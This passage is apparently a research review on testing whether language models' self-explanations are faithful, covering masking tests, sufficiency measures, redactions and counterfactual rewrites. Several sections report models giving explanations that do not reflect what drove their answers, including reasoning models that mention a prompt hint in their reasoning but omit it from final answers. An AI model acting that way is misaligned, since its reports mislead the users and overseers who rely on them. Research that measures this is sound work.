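Their argument matters to anyone who runs a classifier without explanations and later wants to know why it labelled a text as it did. Adding "and list the important words" to the prompt produces an explanation from a slightly different classifier, which may give a different label. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, also doubt self-explanations partly because asking for one can affect the decision. The two-turn chat that Randl and colleagues used avoids the problem, because the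 label is fixed before the model is asked for a rationale. This requires a second query, and the explanation may still be wrong.

### Whether explaining changes the answer

The closest later test of this used quotations instead of single words. Elbakian and Carton (2025), in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro label documents and quote the supporting passages. They took 300 items from each of five datasets and put a few solved examples in each prompt. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

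| Dataset | GPT-4: no explanation | GPT-4: label first | GPT-4: explanation first | Gemini: no explanation | Gemini: label first | Gemini: explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 89.3 | 89.7 | 86.1 | 89.2 | 88.5 | 87.4 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 84.3 | 87.0 | 83.3 | 82.0 | 83.7 | 84.1 |
| WikiAttack (personal attacks) | 77.7 | 79.0 | 74.3 | 70.3 | 72.8 | 69.0 |
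| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 80.9 | 87.0 | 88.8 | 76.7 | 83.9 | 83.1 |
| HealthFC (health claims) | 73.3 | 83.5 | 78.3 | 78.7 | 80.9 | 81.9 |

The paper's results section reports significant differences for GPT-4 on MultiRC, SciFact and HealthFC, although its introduction states that the order does not matter. On all three datasets, putting the label first did better by 3.6 to 5.2 points. Huang and colleagues had found a difference in the same direction with ChatGPT. Gemini showed no significant difference on any dataset.

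Unlike ChatGPT, both models did better with explanations than without on the two medical datasets with long documents. Some of that gain may not be real, because the explanation-first accuracies cover only replies with a valid quotation. On Evidence Inference, 40% of GPT-4's replies had none. If most of those replies were about the harder documents, leaving them out would raise its accuracy. On the other three datasets, few replies lacked a valid quotation, and accuracy with the explanation first was within about four points of accuracy without one.

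Order can matter much more for smaller models. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (Liang, Rippe and colleagues, 2026) tested two models with about 7 billion parameters, changing only the order of answer and explanation in the prompt. One task was a version of e-SNLI in which a picture replaces the premise. On contradictions, Qwen-2.5-VL had an F1 of 79.2% when it explained first and 52.1% when it answered first, and the two orders gave the same answer only 58.1% of the time. LLaVA-1.5 did better when it answered first, with an F1 of 75.6%, compared with 62.4% when it explained first.

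Agreement between the orders is a doubtful sign of faithfulness. Liang and colleagues treat it as one because they expect an explanation of the real reasoning to leave the answer unchanged, whether it comes before or after. But causal faithfulness requires the explanation to influence the label, so a faithful explanation given first can change it. Agreement can also come from a fault in the model. In one task of matching captions to pictures, LLaVA nearly always chose the first picture. Its answers agreed across the orders 98.7% of the time, but only 0.8% of them were correct.

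Training can make one order work better than the other. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) describes models trained on patient records and on rationales that were written with the correct diagnosis already known. A model trained to write the rationale first had to produce one for a new patient without knowing the diagnosis, and its predictions got worse. Training on the same rationales with the diagnosis first restored its performance. The human annotators of datasets such as e-SNLI also knew the label when they marked the words.

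There is also evidence that explanations help, though most of it comes from models reading explanations, not writing them. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) found in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* that adding free-text explanations to the solved examples in a prompt often raised accuracy on classification tasks. Some of the benefit remained when they attached explanations to the wrong examples, so it didn't all depend on what the explanations said about the case. By contrast, *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* (2025) found that giving language models a generated explanation mostly didn't improve their performance, and made it worse on e-SNLI.

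### Before and after in models that reason at length

In explain-then-predict prompting, a model may already be leaning towards an answer before it starts explaining. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested this on five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and four kinds of yes-or-no question. They used a simple classifier to predict the final answer from the model's internal activity just before the first word of reasoning. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored above 0.9 for nearly every model on three of the tasks. On logical deduction, where reasoning helped most of the models a good deal, it scored only 0.69 to 0.88.

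When Cox and colleagues altered models' internal activity to push them towards the opposite answer, the models often wrote reasoning that supported that answer. One model, for example, stated that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. An explanation that comes before the label can still affect it, even if the model would have given the same label without the explanation. On questions about anachronisms, the models rarely needed their own reasoning, but replacing it with a misleading argument changed more than half of their answers.

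The effect depends on difficulty in larger models too. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), Boppana, Ma and colleagues studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, which write out long reasoning before answering. On MMLU, exam questions that mostly need recall, they could read the final answer from the models' internals long before it was clear from the written reasoning. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the internal and written answers developed much more closely together, especially in DeepSeek-R1. Labelling a short film review is probably more like answering the recall questions.

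Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested sentiment classification on sentences from the treebank that Huang and colleagues had used. Reasoning before the label lowered accuracy by 1 point for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 5 points for Claude Opus but raised it by 6 points for GPT-OSS 120B, so it neither helps nor hurts newer models consistently. The researchers then deleted one sentence of the reasoning at a time. This changed GPT-5.4's label in 0.1% of cases, and they call such reasoning decorative. That conclusion goes somewhat further than the test supports. For the review "very, very slow", each of GPT-5.4's steps was enough by itself to give "negative", so deleting any single step would change nothing.

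For OpenAI's o4-mini, the same deletion changed the answer in 88% of cases, which Basu and Chakraborty take as a sign of genuine reasoning. But when given only a single step, o4-mini returned its original label just 1.6% of the time, while random guessing between the two possible labels would match it about half the time. Many of the changed answers were therefore probably missing or unreadable rather than the opposite label.

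A reasoning model asked for a label and then a rationale therefore writes its reasoning first, then the label, then the rationale. It may already have discussed the same words in its reasoning, where they could have influenced the label. The rationale may also leave out parts of the reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) searched for mentions of a hint in the prompt. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its final answers. For DeepSeek-R1 the figures were 95.5% and 72.5%. The count relied on keyword matching, and a short final answer has less room for such a mention, but a gap of 93 points is too large for length alone to explain.

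More reasoning does not seem to make the explanation much better. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measured how much a model's explanations help another model predict the first model's behaviour, at four levels of reasoning effort from none to high. Claude Sonnet 4.5's explanations became slightly more useful as the effort rose, but GPT-5.2's did not.

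## Testing a rationale by removing words

If "greatest" and "ever" are the words that made ChatGPT label a review positive, then the review should look less positive to it without them. Anyone who can query the model can check this, in five steps:

1. Classify the text and record the label, along with its probability if the model's interface gives one.
2. Obtain the rationale and convert it into positions in the text.
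3. Delete the words at those positions, or cover them with a placeholder.
4. Classify the altered text in a new session, using the same classification prompt.
5. Compare the two results.

Madsen and colleagues call the second classification a self-consistency check and require a new session for it. The original chat would still contain the full text, the model's first label and its list of words. The model could then repeat the label without using the altered text, or change it because the conversation implies that it should.

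The term "self-consistency" also reflects a limit on what the test can prove. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue that tests of this kind compare a model's outputs with one another and do not examine the process that produced them. They ran the existing tests for free-text explanations on the same models and data, and the results differed widely. A rationale that passes is therefore consistent with the model's behaviour under one kind of edit, which is useful to know but does not show that the rationale is faithful.

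### The measures

Write x for the full text, r for the rationale, x∖r for the text without the rationale, and f for the score that the model gives to its original label. Then

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x∖r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r)

Suppose a model's score for its predicted label is 0.90 on the full review, 0.40 without the rationale and 0.85 on the rationale alone. Comprehensiveness is 0.50, which is good because removing the rationale should lower the score a lot. Sufficiency is 0.05, which is also good because it measures the loss from keeping only the rationale. Sufficiency can be negative if the rest of the review counted against the label.

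The flip rate needs only labels. Write ŷ for the label and N for the number of texts:

flip rate = (1/N) Σ 1[ŷ(xᵢ∖rᵢ) ≠ ŷ(xᵢ)]

The bracket is 1 if the label changed and 0 otherwise. This works with any model, but a fall in the label's probability from 0.99 to 0.51 scores 0, while a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 scores 1.

If the explanation ranks the words, an experimenter can delete them one after another and record the score each time. If the ranking is good, the score should fall early when the most important words are deleted first, and stay high until only a few words are left when the least important are deleted first. The experimenter can summarise the results by the average fall over all the deletions, or by the share of tokens that must be deleted before the label changes. For ChatGPT, Huang and colleagues found that this share averaged between 50 and 64%, depending on the prompt and the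 explanation method. If the explanation is a short list without a ranking, the experimenter can only run the simpler test of deleting all its words at once.

### One review, nine deletions

Huang and colleagues show one complete run for the review "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever." ChatGPT wrote the scores when it had to explain before predicting.

| Removed at this step | Words and marks left | Score |
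|---|---|---|
| nothing | 10 | 0.90 |
| "ever" | 9 | 0.90 |
| "greatest" | 8 | 0.80 |
| "family-oriented" | 7 | 0.80 |
| "fantasy-adventure" | 6 | 0.80 |
| "One" | 5 | 0.50 |
| the full stop | 4 | 0.50 |
| "movies" | 3 | 0.50 |
| "of" | 2 | 0.50 |
| "the" | 1 | 0.50 |

If the rationale is "ever" and "greatest", its comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. Removing the two words doesn't flip the label, because 0.80 is still well above the 0.5 that separates positive from negative. The rationale looks poor on these numbers.

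But this does not show that "greatest" was unimportant. After four deletions, the review reads "One of the, movies.", which contains no word of praise, and the score is still 0.80. Most likely, the model can fill in roughly what is missing, because "one of the … movies" usually has "best" or "greatest" in the gap. Deleting "One" breaks the pattern, and the score falls by 0.30, the largest drop in the run. Taken literally, the test makes "One" the most important word in the review, which is not a believable explanation. "Greatest" may well have decided the label when it was there, since the test shows only that ChatGPT could still predict the label without it.

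The final 0.50 is doubtful too. Huang and colleagues count a score as positive only if it is above 0.5, so the fifth deletion counts as a flip. But ChatGPT also gives 0.50 to a lone comma, which carries no sentiment, so the score probably means "can't tell" rather than "negative". The average fall over the nine deletions is 0.26, and nearly nine tenths of that comes from the steps after "One" is removed.

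### When the right words go and nothing changes

A correct rationale can fail this test if the model fills in the missing word. Huang and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT treats small gaps as typing errors, much as people do when they read.

Redundant evidence can also make a rationale look unfaithful. Suppose a review contains "superb" and "gripping", and the model gives it 0.95 if at least one of them is present and 0.50 if neither is. A rationale that lists only "superb" has a comprehensiveness of zero, because "gripping" keeps the score at 0.95 when "superb" is removed. Its sufficiency is also zero, which is perfect. Zero on both measures is a sign of redundancy, since the rationale is enough for the prediction but isn't needed. A study that reports only flip rates will count such a rationale as unfaithful.

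Fayyaz and colleagues seem to have encountered this with short biographies of medical staff. Masking Llama-3-8B's prompted rationale changed 37% of its labels before extra training on the task and 16% afterwards. For the words that annotators had marked, the figure fell from 41% to 22%. The model still used the text after training, since masking every word changed 73% of its labels, up from 68%. Fayyaz and colleagues think that training taught the model additional cues, which made it less dependent on any small set of words.

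The test fails when a model is strongly biased toward one label. A model that answers "entailment" to nearly everything will usually give the same answer after words are masked, and Fayyaz and colleagues found that masking the whole input barely changed the labels Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B gave on e-SNLI. Every rationale then scores close to zero, however well chosen. In a sense this score is right, because no word mattered and the only faithful rationale would be an empty list, but it doesn't show whether the model can identify the words that matter when some do.

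Confidence written as text can fail in a different way, because a small but real fall can disappear when the model rounds its numbers. Deleting the top-ranked word flipped at most 18% of ChatGPT's labels, compared with about 25% for RoBERTa, an older and smaller model whose probabilities change gradually. Huang and colleagues also correlated each word's importance with the change in score when they removed that word alone. Occlusion defines importance as this change, so its correlation should have been 1. But removing a word left the score unchanged so often that the correlation was 0.00 with the explanation first and −0.02 with the label first.

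The score may not always have meant the same thing. The prompt requested confidence in the chosen label, but the flip rule treats the score as a degree of positivity. Among the printed examples, a review that calls a film "a hideous, confusing spectacle" has a score of 0.00, while one that complains of a story that "flattens instead of sharpens" has 0.70. The 0.00 looks like a degree of positivity, but the 0.70 could be confidence in a negative label or a mistake. If the meaning changes between the original text and the altered one, subtracting the two scores makes no sense. With an open model, the experimenter can avoid this problem by reading the probability of the label token directly.

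### When the wrong words go and the label flips anyway

Removing words produces text unlike most of what a model learned from, so the model's prediction may change because the text is unusual rather than because meaning was lost. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, describe this distribution shift as a major concern for tests that alter the input of an already trained model. Some researchers respond by retraining the model on altered texts. Retraining takes a lot of computation, is possible only for those able to train the model, and tests the explanation on a different model from the one that made the prediction.

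A flip may not simply mean that information was lost. Fayyaz and colleagues found that on FEVER, a dataset of claims paired with evidence, masking random words changed 12.7% of the labels that Llama-3-8B gave before its extra training, while masking every word changed only 1.3%. Partly masked text can evidently push a model towards a label that it would not give to either the full text or a fully masked one.

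Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that even removing a comma may change a model's answer, and that the same input can produce different answers on different runs. They complain that faithfulness studies rarely measure this sensitivity separately, although it affects every masking test.

Long rationales have an unfair advantage on both main measures. If the rationale is the entire text, its sufficiency is f(x) − f(x) = 0, which is perfect. Its comprehensiveness is the drop in f when the full text is replaced with an empty one, which is usually about as large as the drop can get. Comparisons therefore need rationales of equal length, counted after the program has matched them to the text.

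Experimenters must decide how to count refusals, and this choice can affect the result more than the rationale does. Huang and colleagues found that models sometimes declined to label a fragment, so their prompt told the model to do its best even if the sentence made no sense. The model then gives an answer, but it is often only a guess. Suppose that, of 100 masked texts, 20 get a new label, 50 keep the old one and 30 get a refusal. The flip rate is 20% if refusals count as unchanged, 29% if the experimenter drops them, and 50% if they count as changes. Dropping them is common, but it probably removes many of the texts in which the masked words mattered most. Some later tests allow "unknown" as an answer.

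### Controls that make a score readable

A flip rate of 15% could be good or bad. It depends on how many labels would flip if the experimenter masked other words. Fayyaz and colleagues therefore masked three more sets: random words, with the same limit on their number, the words that annotators had marked, and the whole text. For Llama-3-8B before its extra training, the shares of labels that changed were:

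| Words masked | Medical biographies | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 4.5% | 18.0% |
| Prompted rationale | 36.9% | 15.3% |
| Words marked by annotators | 40.5% | 24.0% |
| Everything | 67.6% | 79.0% |

On the biographies, the prompted rationale did far better than random words, landing about halfway between their result and the ceiling. On e-SNLI it did slightly worse than random words. That difference of 8 items out of 300 could be chance, but there is no sign that the model picked out words that mattered. Without the random words for comparison, its 15% on e-SNLI would have looked like a weak but real effect.

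Removing random words is a weak baseline, because many of them will be function words like "the" and "of". A rationale may beat this baseline only because it contains fewer function words. Drawing the random words only from nouns, verbs and adjectives would make the test harder.

Masking the whole input shows how high the flip rate could go, and this limit is often below 100%. A model must still give a blank text some label, and inputs that already had that label can't flip. If five labels are equally common and blank texts always get the same one, the limit is 80%. A high limit doesn't show that a model is free of label bias. On e-SNLI the limit was 79%, yet Llama-3-8B labelled over 80% of the items "entailment". If it had also given blank pairs that label, fewer than 20% could have flipped, so it must usually have given them a different one, perhaps "neutral", which is a sensible answer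 when there is nothing to compare.

The annotators' row gives the most reason to doubt prompted rationales. Masking the annotators' words changed more of Llama-3-8B's labels than masking the words the model had named itself, even though the annotators knew nothing about the model. Fayyaz and colleagues conclude that there is room for better explanation methods. A good reader's guess about the text can do well on a masking test without any access to the model's computation, so even a high flip rate can't show that a model's rationale draws on that computation.

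To address the worry about commas, a tester could also rerun the unchanged text and, separately, make a harmless edit such as changing the punctuation. If 10% of labels flip after the harmless edit, a 15% flip rate after removing the rationale's words is mostly noise.

### What to put in the gap

Huang and colleagues deleted words outright. This adds no foreign symbols to the text, but it can create evidence that wasn't there. For example, deleting "not" from "not good" makes the review favourable. A placeholder such as "[UNKNOWN]" keeps the neighbouring words apart, although it also signals that something is missing, which may affect the model's prediction. Replacing the word with other text keeps the input fluent, but the result then depends on the replacement. Replacing "greatest" with "best" should change very little, while replacing it with "worst" should change the label.

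*Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this choice matters for current models. It tested eight models or settings from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on two tasks, with 100 artificial inputs per task. In one, the model matched a client, described by 18 fields such as age and financial goals, with one of 13 financial advisors. In the other, it rated the risk of a user's prompt from 1 to 5, where the prompt combined an ordinary request with three or four risky passages. For each input, the model also named the three factors that had influenced it most, choosing from a fixed list. The factors were whole fields or passages rather than words, so matching was not a problem.

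For each factor, Pawar and colleagues computed two shares over three trials, leaving out invalid replies:

necessity = share of trials in which the output changes when only this factor changes

sufficiency = share of trials in which the output stays the same when only this factor remains

Sufficiency here is a success rate, so higher is better, the opposite of Huang and colleagues' measure. The ordinary request and the pool of advisors stayed in place throughout.

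Two ways of replacing the value in a client field were compared for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. When the replacement was the most different valid value, the factors that the models had ranked first, second and third had average necessity scores of 0.62, 0.44 and 0.32. When it was "[UNKNOWN]", the scores were 0.53, 0.34 and 0.25. The order was the same but the scores were lower, so necessity scores from studies that used different replacements are not comparable.

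Even the order of the ranks disappeared when another passage from the same risk category replaced the original. The three ranks scored 0.31, 0.33 and 0.31, whereas a passage from a contrasting category gave 0.71 for the first rank. This is expected if the rating depends on the category, because replacing one jailbreak attempt with another leaves the category unchanged. It is more surprising that almost a third of the ratings changed at all. Any one-point change counted, and some of these changes are probably due to sensitivity to wording, which also affects the other scores.

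The order in which a model named its three factors agreed moderately well with their measured order. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the correlation for the advisors averaged 0.35 for both necessity and sufficiency. For the risky prompts, it averaged 0.43 for necessity and 0.58 for sufficiency. The models named jailbreak attempts most often in the risk task, but harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had more effect on the ratings.

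Pawar and colleagues also report that, in 58% of the advisor cases, some factor that the model left out scored higher than the weakest factor it named. This figure overstates the problem because it compares the best of fifteen unnamed factors with the worst of three named ones. Each was measured with only three trials, so luck alone will often favour the unnamed factor. Averages are more informative: the three named factors had a mean necessity of 0.584, and the three best unnamed ones, picked with hindsight, had 0.561. The model's selection was therefore respectable, about as good as the best three of the rest, but not a reliable guide to what mattered most.

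The task is difficult partly because the prompt told the models to consider both whether the outcome would change if a factor were different and whether the factor alone would determine it. In the advisor task, the two measured orders of the named factors correlated at only 0.18 to 0.35 across models, so no single ranking could do well on both. More reasoning improved the choice of factors, at least for GPT-5.4. The share of advisor cases in which it omitted a factor with a higher sufficiency score fell from 76% without reasoning to 40% at the highest setting. The ordering of the named factors did not improve as steadily.

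### Sufficiency under the model's own beliefs

Instead of one replacement, an experimenter can try many plausible ones and average the results. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) defines sufficiency in this way, as a probabilistic guarantee about the classifier's outcome when one knows only the selected features and has a distribution for the rest. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) gives a compact formula, based on a definition from 2022. In the notation used here it is

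m(x) = Pr[ŷ(z) = ŷ(x)], with z drawn from μ among the inputs that contain r

Here μ is the distribution of inputs, and m(x) is the probability that another text z with the same rationale gets the same label. If the rationale is "greatest", z could be "the greatest film of the decade" or "the greatest waste of an evening". If the inputs come from a fan site, 95% of such texts might be positive. If they come from a collection of sarcastic reviews, perhaps only half would be. The sufficiency is very different even though the model and the rationale are the same.

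Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026) turned this observation into a theorem in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*. An explanation can be sufficient under one input distribution and insufficient under another, unless the model gives the same output for every input that fits the explanation. A sufficiency score therefore needs a stated distribution. A test that deletes words or inserts placeholders implicitly uses one, usually made of texts that nobody would write.

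Their solution is to let the model supply the distribution. Write e for the explanation, x′ for an alternative input and p for probability. An explanation is sufficient if

p(y | x) = ∫ p(y | x′) p(x′ | e) dx′

The left side is the model's output distribution for the original input. The right side is its average output over the other inputs that could have the same explanation. In self-consistent sufficiency, p(x′ | e) is the distribution the explained model itself assigns to inputs when given only the explanation.

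The slides for the paper, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML, describe the procedure. The model answers the task and then explains its answer. Nguyen and colleagues give the explanation back to the model and prompt it to write alternative inputs that fit the explanation. The model answers the original task for each alternative, and the researchers compare the new output distribution with the old one using SCSuff, a metric from information theory.

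To test the rationale "greatest" and "ever", one would have ChatGPT write several reviews that could have this rationale, then classify each in a new session. These reviews are complete texts, so the model can't react to damaged input or fill in a missing word. If it classifies most of them as positive, like the original, the two words are sufficient according to the model's own classifications. If it classifies many as negative, something else in the original review must have contributed to its label. Nguyen and colleagues tested free-text explanations, including chains of thought, so applying their method to a word list extends it.

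The SCSuff paper found that the explanations were generally insufficient, even in a setting it calls favourable because the model writes the alternatives itself and nobody picks inputs to make it fail. The scores agreed with more targeted tests where those were possible. In one such test, the experimenter adds a hint to a question and checks whether it changes the answer without appearing in the explanation. SCSuff doesn't require the experimenter to guess in advance what might mislead the model.

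Larger or more accurate models did not give much better explanations. SCSuff correlated only weakly with model size, accuracy and the spread of the model's outputs. An earlier version of the abstract, titled *Sufficiency is Relative*, described SCSuff as uncorrelated with size, accuracy and uncertainty, so the revised wording allows for a small benefit. Nguyen and colleagues could also predict the highest and lowest scores from the model's internal activity at the final token, which might eventually make it possible to flag a bad explanation without generating alternatives.

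The method can pass a free-text explanation that identifies nothing in the original text. For example, "the review is full of praise" only states the answer, but it will lead the model to write favourable reviews and so pass the test. Word lists are less prone to this problem because they can contain only words from the input. But a low score for a list is ambiguous, because the model may have listed the right words and then written unusual texts around them.

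## Asking the model to redact or rewrite the text

A model can also give its rationale by editing the input instead of listing words. Researchers have asked for this in two ways. For a redaction, they ask the model to copy the text and replace the decisive words with a placeholder. For a counterfactual rewrite, they ask it to change as few words as possible so that its own answer would change. Madsen and colleagues used both requests alongside the word list in their study of film reviews and other texts.

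Both replies are full texts, so a program has to work out which words of the original form the rationale. For a redaction, it aligns the reply with the original and selects every word that was replaced by a placeholder. The alignment also shows which occurrence of a repeated word the model redacted. The program has to allow for small copying changes. For example, when Llama-2-70B redacted "Irish" in the Ned Kelly review, it also changed the "an" before it to "a".

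A rewrite has no placeholders, so Randl and colleagues treated every original token that the model changed as part of the rationale. Llama-3-8B had labelled a review ending "Alas, these are only hints" as negative. Its rewrite ended "And indeed, these are more than just hints", so the rationale is "Alas" and "only". When asked for the most important phrase, the model had returned all five words. The rule misses pure insertions, so if a model turns "a good film" into "not a good film", the rationale is empty because no original word has changed.

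### Three requests compared

Madsen and colleagues tested five open models from 2023: Llama-2 with 70 and 7 billion parameters, Falcon with 40 and 7 billion, and Mistral with 7 billion. They used four datasets:

- IMDB has 25,000 film reviews in its test set.
- bAbI-1 has 1,000 artificial passages with simple questions about a person and a place.
- MCTest has 600 multiple-choice questions about short stories.
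- RTE has 277 pairs of texts, and the model decides whether the first entails the second.

The models could edit only the main passage, while the questions, answer options and hypotheses stayed fixed.

Each edited text went to a new session with the original classification prompt. A new session matters even more for rewrites than for lists, because a chat that contains a request for a positive version may lead the model to answer "positive". Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) found that leaving the earlier conversation in view affects the result. The prompt included a warning that some words might be hidden and allowed the answer "unknown", so the result is usable even when a model does not label an incomplete text.

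A list or a redaction passed if the model could no longer classify the text. A rewrite passed if the model gave it the intended label. To pass, a list has to include all the evidence that could settle the label, while a rewrite only has to outweigh that evidence. A higher pass rate for rewrites therefore doesn't mean that the model located the important words better.

The rewrites also show why Madsen and colleagues kept only correctly classified inputs. If a model labels a positive review negative and is then asked to make the review negative, it could pass the check by returning the review unchanged.

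The results depended on the model, the task and the request. Llama-2-70B's lists passed consistently only on RTE and bAbI-1, and its rewrites only on film reviews. Passing on bAbI-1 is not very impressive, because a person needs just two words to answer each question. Mistral-7B was one of the smallest models, but it was far better than the other four at listing the words that decide a review's sentiment. Falcon-40B's rewrites did badly on every dataset, but it was generally much better than the others at redacting film reviews and MCTest stories. For film reviews, then, the most faithful explanation was a rewrite for Llama 2, a list for Mistral and a redaction for Falcon-40B. A user can't know this without running the checks, and Madsen and colleagues conclude that people shouldn't trust self-explanations in general. They add that a failed check is weaker evidence than a passed one, because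 another prompt might have produced a faithful explanation.

Whether the prompt mentioned "you", "a human" or nobody made little difference to Llama-2-70B's pass rates for redactions and rewrites, as with lists. The choice between "[REDACTED]" and "[REMOVED]" as the placeholder didn't matter much either. The prompt's wording could still change which words the model redacted. When the redaction prompt for the Ned Kelly review mentioned nobody, Llama-2-70B redacted "aKelly", "America" and "Irish". When it mentioned "you" or "a human", the model redacted seven words, including "Ned" and "Australians". None of these versions redacted "awful" or "worst", the two words the same model had listed as essential to the sentiment, and all of them failed, as did the list.

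### Whether the placeholder distorts the test

Madsen and colleagues use the redactions to check whether a model reacts to the strangeness of a masked text rather than to the missing words. When a program masks the listed words, the model receives a text it might never have produced. When the model writes the redaction, the placeholders are part of its own output, so the text should be less unusual for it. If program-made masks distorted the test, lists and redactions should get different scores. For Llama-2-70B, the scores were nearly identical under every version of the prompt.

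This is somewhat reassuring, but less than Madsen and colleagues suggest. A text can be unusual input for a model even if the model wrote it on instruction. Both kinds of text contain the same placeholder, so any effect of the placeholder itself would appear in both scores and cancel out. Equal scores also don't require similar explanations, as the Ned Kelly review shows.

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, compared the requests under stricter conditions. They used two Tulu-2 models, which are versions of Llama 2 with further training in following instructions, and allowed each explanation exactly one word. The model had to list one word, cover one word or change one word. An explanation passed if the label changed in a new session. The pass rates were:

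| Model | Request | Sentiment140 (sentiment) | SNLI (sentence pairs) | AG News (topics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-2 7B | List | 12.0% | 19.9% | 24.8% |
| Tulu-2 7B | Redaction | 10.2% | 24.4% | 23.7% |
| Tulu-2 7B | Rewrite | 17.3% | 7.6% | 8.7% |
| Tulu-2 13B | List | 14.0% | 17.7% | 18.5% |
| Tulu-2 13B | Redaction | 11.0% | 31.7% | 14.9% |
| Tulu-2 13B | Rewrite | 30.3% | 24.3% | 4.9% |

The pass rates for lists and redactions are within five points of each other in five of the six comparisons, which fits the earlier finding. But when Doi and colleagues removed the one-word limit on Sentiment140, the 7B model's lists passed 21.6% of the time and its redactions 7.4%, while the 13B model's passed 23.4% and 12.5% of the time. The models may list more words than they redact. Whatever the reason, the scores aren't always close, so the argument from similar scores works only for some models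 and prompts.

The low rates in the table are partly due to the one-word limit. Doi and colleagues also used occlusion with a placeholder to find the most influential word in each text. On 1,000 Sentiment140 texts, masking that word changed the 7B model's label in 34.2% of cases, compared with 12.4% for the word the model had named. Since 34.2% is probably close to the maximum for masking one word per text, masking the model's chosen words produced about a third of the possible label changes.

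They then trained the models on 50,000 explanations built from these computed words. Pass rates rose in 15 of the 18 combinations of model, task and request. The largest increase on Sentiment140 was for the 13B model's rewrites, from 30.3% to 59.5%. Training on one kind of request also improved results on the others. Madsen and colleagues had suggested looking for this transfer because it would point to a general ability to explain rather than just practice at one format. But a model could get the same benefit by learning which kinds of words usually affect its labels, without tracing any individual decision.

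### Rewrites that change the wrong thing

Randl and colleagues asked for a version of the text that would "flip your assessment" with as few changed words as possible. They used 200 titles of food recalls, which the model had to sort into six kinds of hazard, and 200 short excerpts from film reviews. The shares of rewrites that changed the label were:

| Model | Food recalls | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
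| Gemma-2B | 11% | 39% |
| Gemma-7B | 41% | 95% |
| Llama-3-8B | 29% | 94% |

Much of the gap comes from the prompt. "Flip" is clear for a film review, which has only one other label, but a food recall has five others and the prompt didn't specify which to use. Llama-3-8B often replaced "salmonella" with "e. coli", which is also a biological hazard, so the correct label stayed the same. The Gemma models sometimes just put "salmonella" in bold instead of replacing it. Randl and colleagues think that naming a target class would help.

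A rewrite that fails to change the label can still point to the right words. Randl and colleagues took the tokens that each rewrite had changed and masked them in the original text. For Llama-3-8B on food recalls, these tokens were a highly faithful rationale, even though 71% of the rewrites had not changed the label. The model had found the word that mattered but chosen the wrong replacement. For the Gemma models, the same procedure gave some of the least faithful rationales in the comparison. On film reviews, the words changed by Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B were among the most faithful rationales, as were the words that people had marked.

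A tester can also ask for several rewrites and keep one that works. This is the approach of Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, a follow-up with models of up to 70 billion parameters. They sample candidates at a high temperature, a setting that makes the model's output more varied, and check each one. On average this was 16 times faster than SHAP. They also give a formula for the number of tries needed. In the simplest case, if each candidate works with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n works is

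1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.29, nine tries give about a 95% chance of at least one success. With p = 0.11, reaching the same chance takes 26 tries. Real texts vary more than this, and some will resist every attempt. With this method, the explanation's credibility comes from the check in a new session, which separates the model's good guesses from its bad ones.

### Large changes work and small ones often fail

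None of these pass rates accounts for the size of the edit. When asked to make the Ned Kelly review positive with as few edits as possible, Llama-2-70B wrote a new review in which the film tells the outlaw's story "in a thrilling way". The new session labelled it positive, so it passed. But the model had changed almost every word of the original, and a rationale that contains nearly the whole text doesn't show which words the prediction rests on.

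Nobody can try every possible rewrite of a review, so it is hard to know how small an edit could have changed the prediction. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, avoided this problem by using inputs with only two to four features. In one task, the model had to predict whether a house cost more than $1.5 million from its floor area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. There were only 1,600 possible houses, so they could collect the model's prediction for every one and then find, for any given house, the most similar one with the opposite prediction. The other tasks were predicting income from age and education, and heart disease from four patient details.

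They measured the distance between two inputs x and x′ as

d(x, x′) = (1/p) Σ |x_k − x′_k| / range_k

where p is the number of features and range_k is the gap between the highest and lowest values of feature k. Bedrooms run from 1 to 5, so adding one bedroom is a distance of (1/4) × (1/4) = 0.0625. The excess distance of a rewrite is its distance from the original minus the distance of the smallest change that would have worked. If one extra bedroom was enough and the model added three, the excess is 0.1875 − 0.0625 = 0.125.

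Mayne and colleagues tested seven models, first asking for any change that would reverse the prediction and then for the smallest one. The table gives the percentage of rewrites that worked under the first and second prompts for four of the models:

| Model | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100.0 → 15.2 | 100.0 → 10.3 | 100.0 → 25.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 99.5 → 67.1 | 99.9 → 18.4 | 100.0 → 23.1 |
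| GPT-4.1 | 99.5 → 51.5 | 100.0 → 19.3 | 100.0 → 19.2 |
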